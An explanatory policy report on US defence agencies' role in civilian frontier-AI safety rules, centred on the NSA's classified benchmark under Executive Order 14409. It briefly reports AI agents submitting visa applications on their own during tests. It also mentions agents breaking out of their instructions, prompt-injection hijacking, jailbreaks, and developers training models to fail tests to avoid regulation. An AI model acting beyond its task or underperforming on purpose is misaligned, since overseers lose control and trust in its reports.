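# Should defence agencies help write civilian AI safety rules in the United States?

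## The agencies, the rules and the ways one can shape the other

State legislatures and Congress are writing safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. The rules are civilian and bind private firms, but much of the federal government's technical experience with these models is in the Department of Defense. Companies and advocacy groups disagree about what role, if any, the department's agencies should have in the rules.

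Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, withdrew an AI bill earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that it would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols and disclose incidents, and would protect employees who raise concerns. If a sponsor like Fiefia wanted to add mandatory safety tests, the bill would have to specify which models must take them, what they measure, and what separates an acceptable result from a dangerous one. State legislatures have no laboratories for working this out. The federal employees who know how to test such models work in a small office of the Commerce Department, in the Energy Department's laboratories, and at the National Security Agency, which is part of the military.

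### The defence agencies

The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, also goes by "Department of War". President Trump adopted that name by executive order in 2025, though a formal change needs an act of Congress. Another order, in September 2026, told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and several offices have since changed their names. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone.

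The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research and does not regulate anyone. It dates from 1958, and its job is to create technologies that keep the US military ahead, according to a 2021 Congressional Research Service briefing, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. Its six technical offices share a changing portfolio of research programmes and challenges, which program managers plan and run.

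DARPA reports to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the department's chief technology officer. He has "direct oversight" of the agency, according to his official biography, the Department of War's *Emil Michael*. The office that spreads AI through the armed forces also reports to him, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists him as a member of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on federal AI policy. A DARPA scientist who commented on a civilian bill would therefore be working a few levels below an official who helps make the administration's AI policy.

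The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, leads the department's strategy for data and AI and takes proven tools into wide use. Its best-known system is Maven, software that Palantir built for command and control and for fusing intelligence. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under Michael's command. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion", though supporters argued that the change would tie research more closely to deployment. The CDAO knows about AI mostly as a large customer does. It has also become harder to find the right person there, because the office's website has named only two officials since the renaming, Vincent found.

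The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and secures classified and military networks. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in cyberspace. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the NSA's cyber workforce as one of the strongest in government. The NSA's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, was founded to develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. These resemble the contents of a safety law, but the mission statement on the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page covers national security systems and the defence industry. Most of it concerns protecting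 AI systems from attack and theft, and it deals less directly with harm that a model might do to the general public.

### The civilian agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the Commerce Department's model-testing office. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The office also develops evaluation methods with other agencies, including the Department of Defense.

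On paper CAISI is the obvious place for a state legislator to turn, but the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the news agency that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise its findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it money.

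The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, runs cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government and coordinates security guidance for 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and finance. CISA is also short of people. By Horizon's count, it has lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third acting director.

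The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have more resources, including some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are nuclear weapons laboratories with classified facilities and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Horizon regards the laboratories as a plausible home for some of CAISI's evaluation work if CAISI shrinks. They are civilian because a civilian department funds them, even though some of them design warheads. In this debate, "civilian" refers to who controls an institution and indicates little about the subject or secrecy of its work.

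### What a frontier AI bill contains

A frontier AI bill is a state or federal bill that puts safety duties on the developers of frontier AI. Milder bills typically require a published safety protocol, incident reports and whistleblower protection, as in Fiefia's list. Stricter bills add regular safety assessments and outside audits. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, and Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

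Every such text must also define which models or developers it covers. The three state laws cover a model if its developer used more than a set amount of computation on it. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), similarly covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Such a threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the figure from its own records before any testing. It is also crude, because computation measures how much effort went into a model, and a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one.

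Congress had passed no general frontier AI law by the beginning of December 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several proposals. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner wants a testing process under NIST. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. These proposals differ widely, but each gives the main role to a civilian body.

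Another reason for states to watch Congress is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, and the Democrats who will hold both chambers from January may be receptive. President Trump's administration has tried to override state AI laws by other routes, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these attempts is a statute. For now, then, the sponsor of a state bill who wants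 technical help is drafting rules that could be binding.

### Five degrees of influence

"Help write" can mean several things. A defence agency can affect a civilian rule in at least five ways, listed here in order of how directly each determines the rule's effect on a company.

1. It can publish methods that others adopt. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their instructions, which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. A state drafter could copy the document's definition of a "control incident" into a reporting clause without ever speaking to the NSA. The choices inside the definition would come along with it. It leaves out actions that an attacker induced by planting instructions in text the agent reads, so a state that copied it would hear nothing, under that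 clause, about hijacked agents.

2. It can advise drafters, by commenting on a text, testifying or answering a legislator's questions. The legislator remains free to ignore the advice, but the public may never learn of it. A new AI caucus in the House of Representatives intends to work partly in this way: when an AI system fails, Lau and colleagues write, it will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to inform Congress's response.

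3. It can supply test tools. No defence agency need be involved in this. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests by the company Scale AI that should help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Whoever builds the tool picks the dangers it can detect.

4. It can run the tests. That takes access to the model, often before release, and staff who can make sense of the results. The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, although its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

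5. It can decide which models the rules cover. The NSA already does this in one federal scheme. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 its director determines which models count as "covered frontier models" on the strength of a classified benchmark, a set of cyber-capability tests whose content and pass mark are secret. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) draws attention to the fact that the final word belongs to an intelligence agency, where one might have expected a civilian body such as NIST.

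The order of the list does not reflect how much expertise each role requires. Running a cyber test on a frontier model is hard, and perhaps only a few organisations can do it well. Deciding whom the law covers can be easy, because a legislature can write a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into a bill without a laboratory. Expertise is the usual argument for involving defence agencies, but it supports having them run tests much more strongly than having them decide whom the law covers.

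One can consistently support one of these roles for a defence agency and oppose another. According to Horizon, OpenAI is among those who argue that evaluation should sit under a civilian agency, and it has pressed for a more central role for CAISI. Someone who holds that view could still want the NSA to publish its methods or share its knowledge of how attackers work with CAISI; the NSA's AI centre reportedly already works with CAISI on evaluations. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objects to how the NSA decides coverage. He warns in Breaking Defense (2026) that even if a developer declines to hand over its model, it cannot decline the label, which the NSA assigns through a benchmark "you can’t see or contest". Most of his objection would be answered if the benchmark were public and open to appeal, and it does not apply to the practices of October 2026, which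 are public and voluntary.

These roles can overlap. A state law might cover any model that scored above a certain mark on a named agency's benchmark. Formally, the agency would only have supplied a tool. But if it could revise the benchmark, it could change which models the law covered without a vote in the legislature, and if the benchmark were secret, no one outside the agency could tell that it had done so. Advice can similarly become binding in practice when a drafter lacks the knowledge to question it. Sorting a proposal into one of the five degrees therefore requires looking at who can change the test and who can see it, as well as at the agency's formal role.

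People propose dividing these roles in three main ways. Some want defence agencies to lead, and even to decide which models the rules cover, because these agencies have cleared staff, secure facilities and knowledge of foreign adversaries. Others want a civilian agency to write the rules and make the decisions, with defence specialists advising it and perhaps helping with tests. A third group wants to keep defence agencies at a distance from civilian rules, or limit them to publishing methods that anyone can inspect, because it believes military priorities and official secrecy would crowd out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

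## The case for letting defence agencies lead

The case for a defence lead is mostly about hacking, and it gained support in Washington in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model that can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes the worry that attackers with such a model could find openings faster than defenders could close them. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave a preview to about 150 cyber defenders. By early May the administration was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The White House settled on a narrower, voluntary plan centred on the NSA.

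### Attackers' methods, secret tests and cleared staff

A test of an AI model's hacking ability depends on how well the tester understands attacks. Someone who knows hacking from published competitions will test for published techniques. NSA staff see techniques that rarely reach the open literature, because the agency both spies and defends. The NSA advertises its AI centre's "hacker mindset" and decades of expertise, but its work with Mythos is better evidence than its own publicity. DiMolfetta relays a New York Times report that NSA staff use the model to test the defences of US military networks, and to see how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A standards office in the Commerce Department does not have networks like these to practise on.

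Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that are useful for hacking and cyber defence. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), which quotes him, adds that he also wanted the Commerce Department involved. His remarks therefore support early access, but only partly support a defence lead. The same is true of a reason an unnamed US official gave in May. According to Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), an unsigned blog's copy of a press story, the official wanted intelligence agencies to study and exploit new models before Russia and China learned of their capabilities. If the report is accurate, part of the purpose was espionage. A head start for American spies may be worth having, but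 it has little to do with who should write safety rules for private companies.

A second argument for letting defence agencies lead is that some safety tests need to be secret. If a test requires a model to break into a replica of a power company's control system through an unrepaired flaw, publishing the test would reveal the flaw. Publication would also make the results unreliable, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to do well on them, or to fail them if failing keeps the model out of a regulated category. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a critic of the government's scheme, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that there "may be good reasons to classify the benchmark", though he saw none for hiding how the programme works.

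Export controls offer a precedent for drawing the line where Chilson draws it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recalls that for decades these rules stated their thresholds openly, such as the bit length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A company could look up the threshold and work out its own obligations. This precedent supports secret test questions but not a secret pass mark, which the NSA now has.

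The defence agencies also already have technical staff and computing power. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told KEYT that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, lacks enough of either for rigorous testing. She was comparing CAISI with the big technology companies. Congress could fix the shortage with more funding, but getting staff security clearances and building secure facilities takes time, and developers release new models every few months. Supporters of a defence lead can therefore fairly compare the NSA with CAISI as it is now, rather than with what a well-funded civilian office might achieve later.

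### Executive Order 14409

President Trump turned this reasoning into policy on 2 June 2026, after calling off the signing of an earlier draft a few hours before the ceremony. The earlier draft provided for 90 days of early government access to new models. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. His AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said that cutting the access period to 30 days would let companies comply without delaying their releases, Breaking Defense reported.

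Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives officials 60 days to complete two tasks on frontier models. They must build a classified benchmark and set the threshold for covered frontier models, and they must design a voluntary scheme of early access.

| Step | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the voluntary scheme | The Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director; the Secretary of Homeland Security, through the CISA director | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant; the Commerce Secretary, through the NIST director |
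| Make the determination on covered frontier models | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director; the science and technology assistant; the CISA director; other Department of Defense representatives "as appropriate" |

The Commerce Department appears only in the first row, as a consultant. CAISI can therefore comment through NIST while others build the benchmark, but the order names no role for CAISI once the NSA director applies it. The Treasury is also involved only in the first step.

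The sentence that empowers the NSA director is ambiguous. It refers to "such a determination" just after a passage about determining the threshold, so on a literal reading the director sets the threshold. Ropes & Gray and DiMolfetta take it to mean that the director decides whether a given model qualifies. The director probably does both. Setting the threshold is the larger power because it settles the status of many models at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, so the benchmark alone determines which models are covered.

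The officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored. The order does not list legislatures among the recipients. Section 2 does cover states, but as networks to protect. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where suitable. If a legislator in Utah wanted to use the NSA's threshold in a bill, the order would not entitle the state to see it.

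A developer that joins the voluntary scheme can ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether the model meets the threshold. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which are outside organisations that get the model early. A public launch may come later still. The developer can also work with officials to choose the partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. The order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property during the review, but does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming.

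The order states explicitly that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement through the order, because it would have needed statutory authority that the order does not invoke. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under section 3, so they keep their other powers, such as export controls. A developer that disputes the NSA's label cannot sue on the basis of the order, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

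Several outside reviewers liked the design of President Trump's AI order, even though he favours deregulation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) says a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous is a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 AI order, and that a workable mandatory system would need something like it. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approved for nearly the opposite reason, that the order rejects mandatory licensing. His *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) also warns that classified benchmarks could turn into gatekeeping that favours established firms. Both endorse government measurement, but neither endorsement depends on the NSA doing it.

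Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the government's own use of AI. It instructs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. DiMolfetta reports that they are to do this without delay, through "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, and to use a range of suppliers so that no single company becomes indispensable. The agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, steerable and lawful in operation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to help companies secure their data centres and models. This help could include joint testing and research.

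NSPM-11 strengthens the practical case for a defence lead, because an agency whose analysts use a model every day will learn things about it that a tester with 30 days may miss. The memorandum also means that the NSA has orders to adopt frontier models quickly while it judges how dangerous they are.

### What has come out since August

The officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House then declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, administration officials went through the framework with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other firms, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release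 AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft to the list. Officials had no plans to publish the document. The Daily Signal's sources defended this on grounds of national security and because the framework would keep changing with the technology.

A company's attendance at a meeting does not show that it has handed over a model. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* treats the six companies as participants who alone know the details, but the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event on 27 August. He would not disclose whether any developer had shown the agency an unreleased system, and DiMolfetta concluded that his remarks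 did not establish that the programme was fully running.

Covering "all the models" was only a goal. The White House had told developers that month that the scheme would leave out open-weight models, whose inner settings anyone can download and modify, although The Daily Signal reported that officials were thinking of adding them. The gap matters especially for a cyber threshold, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it.

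One company, OpenAI, has said publicly that it took part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the firm had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He also stressed the value of working with the "safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, so it is unclear how much of the review the NSA did. Neither the companies nor the government has to release results or say who participated. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was asking which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

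This leaves almost no public record by which to judge the defence lead. Altman's description comes from a company that needs the government's goodwill, and nobody has published a test result, a count of the models reviewed or an example of a flaw the review caught. A columnist at Semafor suspects that there is little to hide yet, because government testing of frontier models is still at an early stage. The NSA's benchmark may still be excellent, but outsiders have to take its quality on trust, and the argument from expertise was supposed to give them a reason for that trust.

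Some people think recent events already show how the scheme works in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, making both unavailable to the public for what De Mooy counts as nineteen days. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the broad release waited until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of politics, had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

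The two episodes are good evidence that the White House can hold back a model without a licensing law. They are weak evidence about the NSA, because both happened before the framework existed and the Commerce Department, a civilian body, imposed the export controls. DiMolfetta reports that parts of the NSA even lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no statute, public standard or court governed the decision. That objection would apply whichever agency had made the decision.

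### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group could recommend a wider role for defence officials. Clayton's office coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The group's first job is to reconcile bitterly divided factions in the Cabinet, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had already quarrelled in May over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW.

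Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael lead the force with Clayton. Ferguson became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Kupor took over the federal personnel office that year. Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is a vice chair. The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) counts the 120 days for its recommendations from that meeting, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.

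The leaders have divided the work among themselves. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary safety pledge that the heads of leading AI companies signed in September. Michael is to build a reporting system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A defence official is therefore designing the kind of system that state and federal bills also call for. If companies get used to his forms and definitions, legislators may well copy them.

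Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Two days later Clayton sounded more like a regulator, saying in a television interview that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk (2026) reports that the force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

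### Michael's argument against a new law from Congress

At a technology conference in Napa, California, on 4 November, Michael said the force would publish "in the next week or two" all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies, so that the public could be confident of the companies' conduct. He warned that the alternative was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry". Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reported the remarks and noted that he gave no further details.

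Michael's argument begins with public distrust, and he is right that it is widespread. In polling by CBS News, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately. Michael expects this distrust to push Congress into passing a hasty law. A clear account of the duties companies already have might relieve the pressure. He did not quite say that existing law is enough, but the plan makes little sense unless existing law covers most of what is needed, because an account that revealed large gaps would show Congress where to legislate.

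The list does not seem to have appeared. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement in AI matters and serves as the department's contact point for the Super Intelligence Force. Its founding memorandum also has it help advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That fits Michael's approach, but an enforcement team does not replace a public statement of what the law requires. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations on 18 November for safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, to close a federal oversight "gap".

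Executive Order 14409 gives some idea of what a list of existing laws would contain. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and cites the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. These laws punish misconduct after the event but do not require developers to test models before release or report near misses. They also fit autonomous agents badly. Ropes & Gray sees growing interest in whether companies are liable under the computer fraud statute when their agents exceed their authorised access, and notes that the Supreme Court has read the statute narrowly. A developer whose agent strays into someone else's system during a test has not clearly broken that statute. Clayton's rule that the company is always responsible would be easier to enforce if a legislature enacted it.

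Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting also suggests a gap in existing law, since the force would have no need to consider a mandate if companies already had to report incidents. The chair and a vice chair of the same body thus appear to disagree about whether the present law is adequate, or at least to stress different parts of the problem.

Michael's concern about clumsy drafting is still worth taking seriously. Few members of Congress know how to define a dangerous capability, and a bad definition in a statute can last for years. But this is also a reason for technical specialists, including those in Michael's own department, to advise legislators. In his remarks in Napa, he considered keeping Congress out but not giving it that advice.

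### Biology, loss of control and rule-writing

The case for letting defence agencies lead is strongest when the danger is a model that hacks, but frontier AI bills cover other risks too. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which the Center for American Progress cites, sorts the risks into deliberate misuse, including chemical and biological attacks; malfunctions, including loss of human control; and effects on society as a whole, such as mass unemployment. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures only one kind of misuse.

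The gap is clearest in biology. In September Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. Such research need not involve hacking. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold, and the order would treat it as an ordinary product. If general-purpose models tend to improve in many fields at once, a cyber threshold may still catch most of the models that are dangerous in other ways. But it would not help biologists test those models, because a high hacking score reveals very little about a model's knowledge of pathogens. The Department of Defense employs biologists, at DARPA and elsewhere, but the order does not name a role for them.

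Loss of control is even harder to assess with a cyber benchmark, which measures what a model can do when told to attack. The agents that applied for visas did so without being asked, and a test of hacking ability would not have flagged them, because filling in a web form takes no special skill. To foresee such behaviour, testers have to watch whether a model keeps to its instructions over long tasks, in conditions where it could stray. The NSA co-wrote the October guidance on agents that break out of their instructions, but that guidance concerns how to handle incidents and is weak evidence that the agency can predict them.

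The Super Intelligence Force has acted as though cyber expertise were not enough, commissioning a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report will cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Only the first matches the NSA's benchmark.

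Writing rules is another separate skill. Companies need to know in advance whether a civilian rule applies to them, and the rule has to survive their objections and be definite enough for a court to interpret. Federal agencies usually find the mistakes in a draft by publishing it and taking comments. The NSA's criteria will skip that stage, as Ropes & Gray observes, and developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets them. De Mooy asks for published thresholds, fixed time limits, results that outsiders can understand and someone to hold accountable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for verifiable evidence to replace faith in institutions. An intelligence agency could learn to work like this, but the order does not require it to.

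The need for secrecy does not require a defence agency to make the decision. Under section 3, the Treasury and CISA help build a classified benchmark, so the order already relies on civilian officials to hold clearances and keep secrets. A cleared official at NIST could read the same results as the NSA director and make the same determination.

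## The case for civilian control with defence advice

Supporters of civilian control want a civilian body to write the safety rules, apply them to companies and answer for them in public. The NSA and other defence agencies would contribute what that body lacks, mainly knowledge of foreign attackers and tests that must stay secret. Congress divided responsibility for federal computer security in roughly this way in the Computer Security Act of 1987.

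Suppose a developer tells the Commerce Department that a new model is nearly ready. An official there asks the NSA whether the model can find unrepaired flaws in the control software of a power grid. The NSA runs the test on its own classified network and reports the result and how sure it is. A nuclear weapons laboratory answers a similar question about bomb design. The official weighs both answers alongside unclassified results on biology, decides what the developer must do, and publishes the reasons without the secret details. If the developer disagrees, it can challenge the decision in court. The Commerce Department can thus use the NSA's expertise without running its own hacking unit, while remaining the agency that has to defend the decision.

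The main argument for this arrangement is accountability. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the NSA's secret judgments with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting. Regulators in those fields publish criteria, take comments on draft rules, or keep records that courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually examine. The comparison fits the rules better than it fits hacking tests, because some of those tests have to stay secret. Supporters of civilian control can accept this secrecy because they ask only that a public official explain the decision.

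Another argument is that frontier AI bills cover dangers from several fields, so a regulator has to bring together specialists in all of them and compare their answers. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls a risk catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might evade its developer's control, commit a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

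### CAISI before and after June 2026

The Commerce Department's testing office has already done some of the civilian part of this work. Formerly the US AI Safety Institute, it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the centre as created by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick but not yet established in law. A later secretary could presumably close it without asking Congress.

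CAISI has made voluntary agreements with developers and, according to Horizon, has also evaluated foreign models such as China's DeepSeek V4. The NSA's AI centre reportedly worked with CAISI on evaluations, so companies could deal with a civilian office that had help from military specialists. This is close to what supporters of civilian control want. But the arrangement depended on goodwill, since no law required companies to sign an agreement or act on CAISI's findings.

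Officials were considering moving some of this work by mid-2025, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, named the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as bodies that could take on research into whether AI helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Executive Order 14409 later gave CAISI no formal part in the NSA's scheme beyond consultation through NIST. The companion memorandum, NSPM-11, does not mention the Commerce Department, according to Horizon. It replaced NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The new administration said NSM-25 had caused undue bureaucracy and "dangerous single-vendor dependencies", according to Mondaq, but neither complaint concerns the quality of civilian testing.

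CAISI has kept its agreements and its evaluation mandate. The wider Commerce Department regained influence within weeks of the order, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which mostly deals with chips and chipmaking equipment, supported that action. So the department already has staff who can evaluate models and enforce restrictions.

The civilian agency has too few measurement staff, and a civilian official can ask the NSA good questions only with the help of staff who understand the answers.

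### What OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists propose

OpenAI wants the government to make CAISI its main institution for evaluating frontier models, developing standards and certifying independent assessors, according to a news story reposted on longform.social. CAISI is a civilian office, but it would coordinate with national security agencies and international partners, so defence agencies would keep a part in the work.

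The company has a stake in the outcome because its models would be among the first that CAISI examined. Shreeya Deshpande, an analyst at Everest Group, called the proposal a "credible middle path between voluntary commitments and licensing" and noted that it would preserve developers' control. A developer may like a civilian evaluator partly because it could not stop a release. That is a reason to check what would happen if a model did badly in an evaluation, though it would not make the proposal wrong.

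The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in a framework built on mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. The evaluator cannot block a release, and a developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, so the requirement would have force only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. With too few staff, it would delay releases without ensuring that they were tested. The institute also points out that the framework relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. Since there are only about five frontier laboratories, it suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent. Having so few companies also makes defence advice more practical, because a few specialists on loan from the NSA or a weapons laboratory could make a real difference.

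A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* takes the NSA's scheme as given and tries to fix it. It objects that the NSA helps to set the secret standard and then makes the final decision about which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Those mistakes might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one pass. Developers also have little reason to volunteer for a test when they cannot examine it or check that officials apply it consistently to their competitors.

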